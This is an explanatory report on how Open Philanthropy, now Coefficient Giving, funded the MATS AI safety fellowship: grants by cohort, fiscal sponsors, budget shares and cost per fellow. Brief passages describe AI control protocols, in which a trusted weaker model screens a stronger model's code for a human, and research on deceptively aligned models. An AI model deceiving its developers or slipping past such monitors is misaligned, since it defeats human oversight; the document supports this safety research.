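# Open Philanthropy's funding of MATS and other mentored AI safety research fellowships

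## The funder, the programme and the case for paying for mentorship

MATS is an AI safety research fellowship. For about three months, it places people who want to enter the field with established researchers, who choose the fellows they will mentor and guide them through a project. The name first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Students at Stanford started the programme as a side project. Most of its money has since come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and also supports other organisations that run similar fellowships.

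AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some test models for dangerous abilities or signs of deception, and others design safeguards in case a model works against the people running it. Adam Kaufman, for example, came to the subject through a student reading group at Harvard and spent his MATS fellowship at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Redwood develops "control" protocols, which are meant to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. In a simple protocol, a weaker model that the researchers trust reads code written by a stronger model and passes the most suspicious pieces to a person. Kaufman took time off his degree to stay at Redwood and still works there, according to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, and her essay is the fullest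 public statement of why the funder pays for programmes like MATS.

### Where the money comes from

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that when the couple began, most advisers urged them to follow their passions, which was little help because they had no fixed idea of where to give. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, rather than hire a foundation staff. Their separate project with GiveWell, set up to research causes and recommend grants to them and any other donor who shared their approach, became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

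The division of labour has lasted. Open Philanthropy's staff looked for projects, investigated them and wrote up a case, and Good Ventures or another donor paid. This is why Open Philanthropy's grant notices use the word "recommended", as in the May 2025 notice for MATS reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. Good Ventures sometimes turns down opportunities that Open Philanthropy's staff think outstanding, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Approval inside the organisation has become quick. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

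Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article mostly about allegations that the outlet had not checked. The article also reports that Moskovitz has said all of the couple's shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are in their foundation. Anthropic employs MATS alumni, so the foundation holds part of a company that hires people whose training the donors paid for.

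*Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) announced that the organisation was turning its programme areas into funds that several donors can pay into, and put its total giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than double that in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include malaria, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Its technical AI safety team accounted for $157 million of this, in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before.

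Spending on AI has risen again since. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported committing a combined $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls it the largest funder of AI safety work. In its 2025 appeal to other donors, the organisation acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's philanthropic money, and that other funders could correct its blind spots.

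### Two teams

Two of the funder's teams have made grants for fellowships. The technical AI safety team mainly pays for research. The capacity-building team tries to increase the number of people who work on preventing global catastrophes, now mostly ones involving AI. According to Bergal, this team had 11 staff in early 2026, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. MATS is one of its largest grantees, along with BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that has run its own fellowship.

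The two teams' work overlaps, and a research fellowship falls under both. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals that bring new people into the field, support those already in it, or add to public discussion of the subject. Under this call, the funder would probably not pay for an academic laboratory's research in general but might pay for a mentorship programme in the same laboratory. Fellows at MATS learn by producing research, so a grant to MATS pays for both training and research. The funder has also changed how it classifies MATS. It placed its grant for the third cohort under risks from advanced AI, according to the notice copied in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, while its May 2025 notice places MATS under capacity building.

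The technical team also mentors MATS fellows. Four of its staff run a stream together. A stream is a project with its own places, led by one mentor or team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the work as junior grantmaking. Fellows help investigate proposals, sound out people who might start neglected projects, and draft parts of future calls for proposals. MATS therefore trains people for its main funder, among other employers.

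### What a mentored fellowship is

A mentored research fellowship is a short, paid, usually full-time placement in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced researcher who has agreed to supervise them. The programme provides what the mentor would otherwise have to arrange, mainly a stipend, a desk and staff who keep the project moving. Mentors generally keep their jobs elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's category "training and mentorship programs" is broader and also includes internships, residencies, bootcamps and courses.

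A taught course gives many people the same material and requires little or no original research. BlueDot's virtual courses had trained over 4,500 people by October 2025, more than any programme could train if each participant needed a researcher's attention every week. Open Philanthropy described such courses as the "top of the funnel", an easy way for people to find out whether they want to go further.

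A PhD offers supervision and original research, but it takes years, and a university admits the student and sets the requirements for a degree. A fellowship leads to no degree, but fellows can leave with a piece of work, often a paper, and the opinion of someone employers trust. Some fellows pause a doctorate to take part. Marius Hobbhahn did so in early 2023 to join MATS, where he concluded that deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, was the most serious problem and that nobody was building tests for it. He then founded Apollo Research to build them.

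The funder also gives money directly to individuals. Its career development and transition funding covers graduate study, professional training and self-study at any career stage, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. These grants give people time, but recipients still have to find a supervisor and colleagues. The funder's staff also have to judge each applicant themselves, whereas mentors do much of the judging in a fellowship.

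### The funder's reasoning

The argument for paying for mentorship starts from a shortage of people. When Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, the field was so small that it mostly paid for "talent pipelines and early-stage research centers" and left grantees free to try different approaches. Its chief executive recalled in the 2025 letter that this felt highly speculative, and that the field at first lacked both people and a clear idea of what to do. By early 2025 he thought the field had a clearer idea of what to do, better models had made safety experiments easier to run, and the main limits were money and talent. The September 2026 update, written when far more money was available, still reported more promising projects than people to carry them out.

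Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 appeal that progress in AI has greatly increased the number of qualified researchers who want to work on safety, but that finding a mentor and a first research opportunity "is often a roadblock". The problem is partly circular, because employers want evidence that candidates can do safety research, and candidates can hardly produce any without someone who knows which questions are open and which have been tried. Few people know this, and they have full-time jobs. A programme that finds and pays the candidates and handles the administration makes it easier for these researchers to mentor them.

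Bergal's multiplier argument, which she introduces as the naive case for her team's work, gives good researchers a reason to spend time on mentorship. Someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled the work that their own career would have produced. Suppose that a researcher gives up a fraction *f* of a career's work, and that with probability *p* this adds a colleague who would not otherwise have come and whose work is worth a share *q* of the researcher's own. The field gains when *pq* is greater than *f*. A mentor who gave one day a week for thirteen weeks would use 13 of perhaps 7,000 working days in a thirty-year career, so *f* would be about 0.002, and even a small chance of one extra modest career would make up for the lost work. These figures are illustrative and leave out the programme's staff and budget, which are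 most of what the funder pays for.

Bergal says the argument depends on how good the forgone work would have been and how easy it is to bring in people of similar ability. She offers evidence mainly for the second. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, valuable work on catastrophic risks to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25 per cent, followed by the career advisers 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent. MATS, which was still young, got six mentions, or 2 per cent.

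The survey is decent evidence that deliberate programmes affect careers, though the funder designed it partly to evaluate its own grants, and the respondents were already in the field or close to it. It is much weaker evidence for mentorship in particular, and it can't settle how many of these people would have entered the field another way, which is the quantity *p* in the argument above. Bergal also draws on cases such as Hobbhahn's, and on her impression that people who had considered a career change only in the abstract online come to treat it as a real possibility when they meet others at the same stage in person. She thinks programmes can have this effect without being exceptionally good, though she calls that a generalisation from anecdotes.

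If experienced researchers know best which projects and which newcomers are promising, the funder can pay for the programme and leave both choices to them. The chief executive warned in his letter against treating grantees as subcontractors in the funder's own plan, a common habit among large foundations. Funding fellowships also saves staff time, because one grant supports scores of newcomers whom the funder's staff would otherwise have to assess one at a time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice from the funder's AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in a first year, and reports that money sits idle because there are too few staff to investigate grants.

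Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Bergal interviewed for her essay, described MATS and his own organisation as following two different philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which had done better, but thought MATS "at the very least competitive", and said that any rule of thumb that would have told people not to work on it early had turned out badly. Redwood is also a grantee of Coefficient Giving, so he is not disinterested, although his praise carries some weight because MATS follows a different model from his own.

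Bergal concedes that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, readers raised a more specific worry, that such programmes also train people who go on to make AI more capable. One commenter answered with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But this assumes that the ratio is what matters, and someone who believes that each extra capabilities researcher brings the danger closer will still see the extra 500 as harmful. A better reply in the same thread was that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that a training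 programme can do little to speed it up.

The other main objection is that there may be too little time for training to be worthwhile. One reader guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already put less money into the earliest stages of training. If human researchers will matter for only a few more years, the lifetime of work in the multiplier argument shrinks to those years, and learning takes up a larger part of it. One reply was that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of becoming involved. On that view, short timelines are a much stronger reason against work with schoolchildren than against a three-month fellowship for people who can already program or do research. The funder has reached the same practical conclusion. It now plans for the possibility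 of transformative AI within a few years and expects a wave of new donors. Since organisations need time to hire and grow, it would rather pay for their expansion now than in two years.

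## MATS from 2021 to 2026 and the grants that paid for it

Open Philanthropy funded MATS from the program's first round. Between November 2021 and May 2025 it published sixteen awards, totalling $43.6 million, to MATS or to organisations that helped run it. The last award, $23.6 million for two years of general support, was larger than the other fifteen combined, and the recipient may spend it on anything within its mission. Each earlier award paid for particular cohorts or costs, and until June 2024 they all went to organisations other than MATS.

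### A trial at Stanford

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group of Stanford faculty and students who work on threats to humanity's survival. Its one mentor was Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded three grants totalling $195,000 for the trial. It described a two-month programme in which a mentor would supervise students' research on AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Open Philanthropy also mentioned support it had given that May, before MATS began.

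The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles administration for university groups working on existential risk. American private foundations such as Good Ventures can give to a public charity with few formalities, but tax law requires them to monitor how most other recipients spend a grant. A student project has no charitable status of its own. Stanford could have received the money for it, but universities usually keep part of a grant for overheads and apply their own hiring and spending rules.

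A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives a grant for a project, holds the money in its own accounts, signs the contracts, pays the bills and reports to the donor, while the project's organisers decide what happens in the programme. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, where the charity publishes its donations and legal documents, describes BERI as its fiscal sponsor until 2024. Open Philanthropy wrote instead of a "collaboration" between BERI and SERI.

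### Berkeley and London

The second cohort was in Berkeley in summer 2022. Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $1,008,127 for it in April 2022, about five times what it had given for the trial. Its grant description now referred to "talented scholars" rather than students working under a mentor, and said they would get talks and workshops as well as research mentorship, and would meet alignment researchers in Berkeley. Bergal's point about meeting others at the same stage applies better to a cohort that shares a city with several research groups than to a handful of students on a campus.

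Open Philanthropy updated the amount in January 2023, after the summer ended. The date on its notices therefore marks when a commitment began, but the amount listed may include later changes.

Some of the summer's fellows continued their work in London, in a further funded period that MATS calls an extension. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $457,380 to Conjecture, a London alignment research company, for office space and operations support. It gave Conjecture another $245,000 in April 2023 for the next cohort's London extension. MATS had no organisation of its own in Britain, and Conjecture already had an office there. The first London award was 45 per cent of what BERI received for the summer in Berkeley.

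### One cohort, three recipients

MATS ran its third cohort in winter 2022–23. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded BERI $2,047,268 for the cohort and made three grants totalling $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped newcomers to the field. Conjecture received $245,000 the following spring, bringing the cohort's funding to $3.8 million, more than two and a half times the amount for summer 2022 and its London extension.

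BERI was the sponsor and held the programme's money, and Conjecture provided rooms and logistics in London. AI Safety Support's role is less clear, because Open Philanthropy described the programme in nearly the same words in its notices for BERI and AI Safety Support and did not explain how they divided the work.

AI Safety Support may have paid MATS fellows while BERI paid for the rest of the programme, since two other grants to AI Safety Support were for the people taking part. In October 2024 it received $709,567 so that up to ten mentors and scholars could continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. It also received $617,000 "to support individuals participating in the Astra Fellowship", according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship*. Astra paired independent safety researchers with experienced advisers for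 two or three months. Paying dozens of people who are not employees and may live in several countries is a separate administrative job from renting offices and employing staff, and an organisation that already does it can do it for more than one fellowship.

The amounts do not fit this reading very well. AI Safety Support received 43 per cent of what the two charities got for winter 2022–23, 74 per cent for summer 2023 and 22 per cent for winter 2023–24. If it had paid all the stipends and nothing else, its share should have been steadier. Other donors' gifts or money left over from an earlier round could explain some of the variation.

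For the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $428,942 to BERI and $1,240,840, in three grants, to AI Safety Support. Each notice mentions the award to the other charity. Together the grants came to $1.7 million, less than half the sum for the previous winter. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the drop. It does not necessarily mean the cohort was half the size, since Open Philanthropy was not the only donor and an organisation can carry money over from one cohort to the next.

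Grants rose back to a total of $3.4 million for the fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24. Open Philanthropy awarded $732,631 to AI Safety Support in November 2023. BERI received a further $2,641,368 in two grants, which both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* list. Open Philanthropy now described MATS as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and no longer mentioned SERI, so the Stanford connection apparently ended between June and November 2023, about two years after the trial. The programme had also been renamed the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and covered interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and governance (the study of rules and institutions that might control AI) as well as alignment.

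### Independence from BERI

MATS took over its own finances in 2024. MATS Research is now an independent public charity. Its published documents include its application for tax exemption, the tax authority's decision, and a form 990-N for 2023, the short notice that American charities may file when they normally take in no more than $50,000 a year. The corporation therefore existed in 2023, when BERI still handled nearly all the programme's money.

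The handover took more than a year. BERI paid MATS Research $1,000 on 29 January 2024, $499,000 four days later, $500,000 in each of May and June, and $450,000 in March 2025. BERI was probably passing on the remaining money it held for MATS, including some of the $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded it in November 2023. If so, adding the donations MATS lists to the awards Open Philanthropy lists would count part of that money twice.

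The first award to MATS itself was $3,382,029 in June 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. It paid for two cohorts, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. MATS received $3,000,000 on 11 June and $382,029 on 15 November, which add up to the award. Open Philanthropy counted two grants in this award. The two payments are probably those grants, in which case the second reached MATS after the summer cohort had finished.

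After MATS became independent, Open Philanthropy still sent some of its funding through AI Safety Support. AI Safety Support received $2,381,609 in May 2024 for the same two cohorts, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and the $709,567 for the extension came in October. Nearly half of the money it received for MATS came after MATS had become a charity that could accept grants itself. Open Philanthropy therefore can't have used AI Safety Support only because MATS lacked legal status. AI Safety Support was probably doing work for the programme that MATS was not yet ready to take on.

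Two more awards followed for the winter 2024–25 cohort. The first, $660,000 in December 2024, covered fellows' research expenses, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, and MATS received the whole sum on 30 December. The second, a pair of grants totaling $2,321,550 in March 2025, paid for the cohort's extensions, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. These brought the total for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 to $9.5 million, in five awards over eleven months. By then the funder was adding money mid-year for needs the main awards had not covered.

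The following table lists all sixteen awards. MATS gives its cohorts numbers, and 1.0 is the Stanford trial.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Cohort and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | 1.0, the trial |
| April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | 2.0, summer 2022 |
| October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | 2.0, London extension |
| November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | 3.0, winter 2022–23 |
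| November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | 3.0, winter 2022–23 |
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | 3.0, London extension |
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | 4.0, summer 2023 |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | 4.0, summer 2023 |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | 5.0, winter 2023–24 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | 5.0, winter 2023–24 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | 6.0 and 7.0, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
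| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | 6.0 and 7.0, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to ten mentors and fellows |
| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | 7.0, research costs |
| March 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | 7.0, extensions |
| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | General support for two years |
| **Total** | | **$43,637,311** | |

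The fifteen awards before May 2025 total $20.0 million. BERI, AI Safety Support and MATS Research each received between $6.3 million and $6.6 million of that, and Conjecture received $0.7 million. About a fifth of the total was specifically for extensions.

### What general support changed

The general support accounts for 54 per cent of the total. It covers two years, so annual funding grew by only a quarter, from $9.5 million for summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 to $11.8 million.

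Payments to MATS in 2025 were higher than this. MATS lists $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving on 23 July 2025, paid through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that holds accounts for donors and makes grants on their advice. The amount is $20 short of half the award and looks like the first of two yearly instalments. MATS also lists $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving in September, through a similar charity, and $4.6 million directly from Good Ventures in May. These payments total $20.0 million for the year. The first instalment and the March award for extensions would explain $14.1 million, which leaves about $5.9 million without a matching notice.

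MATS may have received part of its second year's money early, in which case the total in the table is right. The funder may instead have made further grants without publishing them, which would put the true total nearer $49.5 million. MATS lists no cash donations for 2026, so its accounts do not yet show whether a second instalment arrived.

Open Philanthropy often reported two or three grants together, so the fifteen earlier awards consisted of 27 separate grants. They averaged about $740,000, and each was for a particular purpose, such as a cohort, an extension, an office in London or research costs. MATS could not simply move money saved on one purpose to another. Its staff had to keep several separate budgets, and for some cohorts two other organisations kept their own.

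The timing of the grants was also awkward, because a programme has to recruit mentors and choose fellows months ahead. Applications for winter 2027, for example, closed nineteen weeks before the first day. Open Philanthropy made its awards for summer 2023 in June, the month in which the summer 2025 cohort later started, and its awards for the two winters before 2024 in November, though grantees may learn of a decision before the date on the notice. With two years of funding in hand, MATS can advertise places, hire permanent staff and rent offices for cohorts a year away.

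General support also saved work for the funder, which is short of grantmakers. Its staff had made at least eleven decisions about MATS or one of its partners in three and a half years. The change also fits its chief executive's view that a funder should not treat grantees as subcontractors.

The main drawback of general support is that Open Philanthropy gave up regular chances to stop or change course. When it paid cohort by cohort, it could review the last cohort before paying for the next, and it appears to have done something like this, since most of the grant notices refer to the previous award. It could also choose which costs to fund, as it did with research costs in December 2024. Under general support MATS makes these choices itself, and a failing programme could run for longer before the funder had a natural occasion to withdraw. The risk seems modest because Open Philanthropy had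 watched seven cohorts before it changed its method. For MATS, the drawback is that a single renewal decision now affects several cohorts.

Open Philanthropy also placed the general support under capacity building alone, whereas it had divided the earlier awards between that area and risks from advanced AI. In June 2023 it placed BERI's grant for the summer cohort under risks from advanced AI, and AI Safety Support's grants for the same cohort under building the community of people who work on global catastrophes. In May and June 2024 it placed the main awards under capacity building, and in October and December it placed the extension and the research costs under risks from advanced AI.

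That division matches the work of the two teams, except that the research extensions of March 2025 were again classed as capacity building. Going by the wording of the notices, $10.7 million of the $20.0 million before general support came under the AI area and $9.3 million under capacity building. A grantee supported by two teams has to satisfy both, but it can still seek support from one if the other loses interest.

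### Three cohorts a year

The summer 2025 cohort (8.0) ran from 16 June to 22 August in Berkeley, with an optional extension of six to twelve months for some fellows. MATS had set its first application deadline for 18 April, before the general support arrived, so winter 2026 was the first cohort it could plan from the start with two years of funding. By 2025 the mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Hobbhahn's Apollo Research, among others.

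In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors over four years. Few cohort sizes have been published for the early rounds, but the total is low enough that they must have been much smaller than recent ones. If the total covers the eight cohorts up to summer 2025, the average was about 56 fellows. Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS on the Effective Altruism Forum after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, said the program was taking 100 fellows twice a year.

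Kidd, who was raising money at the time, wrote that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted to expand the winter and summer 2026 cohorts to 120 fellows each, add an autumn cohort, and start a residency of one to two years. His appeal suggests that the general support was enough for MATS at its existing size but not for all of this growth. Apart from BERI's transfer, smaller donors gave under $1 million in 2025, so Coefficient Giving was the most likely source of the additional money, even if MATS could attract more small donors.

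MATS planned 120 places for its summer 2026 cohort (10.0), the last on the old schedule of two cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September 2026 and runs until 4 December. MATS said the change would expand its capacity for research and training. It also added two tracks, one for people who want to found organisations or build the field and one for biosecurity, which aims to prevent engineered or natural epidemics. Biosecurity is far from the alignment problems that the first fellows studied with Hubinger in 2021, and an award for an alignment programme might not have covered it. General support lets MATS make such decisions itself, as long as they fit its mission.

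Fellows in the autumn cohort work in Berkeley or London, according to MATS. In 2022 and 2023, Conjecture provided a place in London for fellows who had finished the main programme in Berkeley. MATS now runs its main programme in London as well, and it has set up a British subsidiary, MATS Research UK. The American charity is the subsidiary's only member and guarantor, so it controls the company without owning shares. The subsidiary lets MATS hire staff, rent space and pay people in Britain without a partner such as Conjecture.

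The winter 2027 cohort will last twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April, two weeks longer than the summer 2025 and autumn 2026 cohorts. Applications for it closed on 6 September 2026, three weeks before the autumn fellows arrived, so MATS was choosing one cohort while preparing for another. With three cohorts a year, MATS has fellows for about 32 to 34 weeks a year, before counting extensions, but it needs staff and offices all year, so a separate grant for each cohort would suit it badly.

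If all three cohorts reached 120 fellows, MATS would take in 360 people a year, about four-fifths as many as in its first four years combined. Its current funding may not last through a full year at that size. The two years of general support, counted from the date of the award, end in May 2027, a month after the winter cohort finishes. The summer 2027 cohort will be the first to depend on a new funding decision, unless the funder has already renewed its support without announcing it.

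## The funder's share of the budget and the cost of a fellow

If the funder did not renew its support in 2027, MATS would have little income left. In 2025 about 96 per cent of the cash it received came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. MATS publishes the date and amount of each donation it has received since leaving BERI's sponsorship, and the table adds these up by donor.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
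|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | none |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | none | $289,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | none |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | none | $68,294 |
| Donor accounts at Vanguard and Schwab | $44,000 | $50,000 |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Tanmay Khattar | none | $12,000 |
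| **Total** | **$6,248,394** | **$20,891,404** |

### The share in 2024 and 2025

In 2025 Coefficient Giving paid $11,823,980 and $3,629,280, and Good Ventures paid $1,520,150 and $3,038,300. Together these payments total $20,011,710, or 95.8 per cent of the year's cash. If BERI's $450,000 also came from the funder, the share rises to 97.9 per cent.

The same calculation for 2024 gives only 65 per cent, which is too low because some of the money passed on by BERI, the second-largest donor that year, had probably come from Open Philanthropy. BERI's 2024 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's database of American charities, records $3,219,325 of spending on MATS, including $1,521,400 passed to MATS Research. Adding the $450,000 of March 2025 brings the total to $3.67 million. Open Philanthropy's last awards to BERI for the programme, in November 2023, came to $2,641,368.

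At least $1 million of BERI's money for MATS therefore came from somewhere else. Some may have been left over from older Open Philanthropy awards. BERI also took gifts for MATS from individuals, according to a donor who commented on its fundraising page at Manifund, a site where people fund projects in public. Open Philanthropy's share of MATS's 2024 cash was between 65 per cent, if none of the $1.5 million came from Open Philanthropy, and 89 per cent, if all of it did.

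This sum leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to AI Safety Support, because the money never entered MATS's accounts. Adding the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy awarded that charity for MATS in 2024 moves the range to 76–92 per cent. The November 2023 awards make up 72 per cent of the $3.67 million. If the same proportion holds for the money BERI passed on in 2024, Open Philanthropy's share was about 88 per cent, assuming nobody else gave AI Safety Support money for MATS.

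Combining 2024 and 2025 reduces some chance effects of timing. Under any of these assumptions, the funder supplied between 89 and 96 per cent of the money over the two years.

### Cash received and money spent

The cash a charity receives in a year can differ greatly from its budget, because donors often pay in advance. MATS Research had income of $6,308,393 and spending of $2,926,442 in 2024, according to its tax return, also on Siviq, so over half of the income was unspent at the end of the year. Founders Pledge paid its $584,000 on 27 December and Open Philanthropy paid $660,000 on 30 December, which left MATS almost no time to use either sum that year. The income on the return is $59,999 higher than the total of MATS's list of donations. The return also includes $60,000 owed to MATS at the end of the year, which would explain the difference.

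Other organisations were still paying some of the programme's costs. BERI spent about $1.7 million on MATS in 2024, excluding what it passed to MATS Research. Together, BERI and MATS Research spent $4.6 million, not counting anything AI Safety Support paid.

On the return, MATS Research reported no grants to individuals in 2024, which fits the idea that AI Safety Support was paying fellows. MATS Research may instead have recorded stipends under another heading, since it put $1,001,411 under "program specific expenses".

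In 2025, by contrast, MATS received money for periods well beyond the end of the year. The July payment, probably the first instalment of general support, would normally last until mid-2026. It is less clear what periods the other $8.2 million covers. The May and September payments, alone or combined, don't match the $2,321,550 that Good Ventures lists as a March award for extensions.

The $4,558,450 that Good Ventures paid on 6 and 7 May probably includes the award for extensions made two months earlier. The remaining $2.2 million could have gone towards the summer cohort, which began in June, since the first instalment of general support did not arrive until late July. The $3.6 million paid in September may have funded that cohort's extensions, since it came exactly three weeks after the cohort finished, about when extensions would have started. If these guesses are right, the funder was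 still paying for particular cohorts in 2025 alongside its general support, through grants it had not published separately.

MATS's list shows no cash for 2026, but it is probably incomplete for that year. Kidd's account on Manifund, which handles donations to MATS, shows a $340 withdrawal, apparently from early 2026, that is not on the list. The sum is trivial, but the omission means that the absence of a second instalment from the list is poor evidence that the funder hasn't paid it.

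### The other donors

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate money, made the largest gift to MATS from anyone other than Open Philanthropy and BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, made the next largest. MATS does not state what either gift was for. It had earlier named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as one of the sources it generally sought money from.

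The Foresight Institute, which supports work on emerging technologies, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, gave about $70,000 each. MATS has named both as funders of its alumni's independent research, so these gifts may have paid for particular people or projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294, an uneven sum that looks like a budget for specific costs. The $94,000 from accounts at Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable came from donors MATS does not name.

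Manifund's donors are the easiest to connect to a result. By 2026 they had given MATS about $290,000, four-fifths of it in two gifts of $150,000 and $80,000. Most of the money either came before MATS began its own list or went through another organisation. Kidd withdrew $190,178 for the winter 2023–24 cohort and later told donors on Manifund that they had paid for 8.5 additional fellows at $22,400 each, which comes to almost the same sum. By late 2024 he estimated the number of additional fellows at about 11.

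AI companies have given MATS computing rather than cash. By MATS's estimates, Anthropic gave model access worth $35,000 in late 2024, Google gave $100,000 of credits in November 2025, and OpenAI gave subscriptions and coding tools worth $120,000 in March 2026. Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave research grants of unstated value. The listed amounts total $255,000, enough to cover the computing budgets of about 14 fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort. The time the companies' researchers spend mentoring MATS fellows is probably worth more to the programme than the credits.

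### What a fellow costs

Kidd and MATS have given several figures for the cost of a fellow, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Cohort | Stated cost per fellow | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $35,000 | One whole fellowship, without staff time |
| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | An additional fellow, calculated afterwards |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | An additional fellow |
| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | An additional fellow |
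| 2026 | $40,800 | An additional fellow |

The figures for 2023 and 2026 suggest a rise of 17 per cent, but the cost of an additional fellow rose by 67 per cent between summer 2024 and 2026. Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional fellow in late 2024 and $40,800 a year later.

Computing probably accounts for much of the recent $40,800 figure. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, along with housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks, or about 2.3 months, the stipend comes to $11,500 and the computing budget to $18,400. If the $40,800 applies to that cohort, about $10,900 remains for everything else. A fellow who studies governance may use much less than the computing budget, and free credits from the companies reduce the bill further.

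The marginal cost of a fellow is what MATS would spend to admit one more person to a cohort that is already planned. The average cost is the whole budget divided by the number of fellows, so it includes permanent staff, recruitment, accounting and other things MATS must pay for whether it admits 99 fellows or 100.

The two-year grant comes to $11,824,000 a year, an average of $59,120 per fellow at the roughly 200 fellows a year MATS was taking. At the marginal cost of $40,800, 200 fellows account for $8.16 million, and the other $3.66 million would be the fixed cost. Spreading that fixed cost over more fellows would lower the average to about $56,000 with 240 fellows a year and $51,000 with 360.

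The last figure is optimistic, because fixed costs rise with an expansion of that size. A third cohort needs people to run it in months when staff previously prepared for the next one. MATS had eight full-time staff when it quoted the 2023 figure, and it reported 27 employees on its 2024 tax return, including anyone who worked there for part of the year. Even with no new fixed costs, going from 200 fellows to 360 would cost another $6.5 million a year.

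The $59,000 average is rough. It overstates the cost of the main programme because general support also pays for extensions and work with alumni. But if the funder paid separately for some of the summer 2025 cohort, or if other donors paid for some fellows, the true total per fellow was higher. Dividing all the 2025 cash by 200 fellows gives $104,000, which is certainly too high as an annual cost because much of that money was for 2026.

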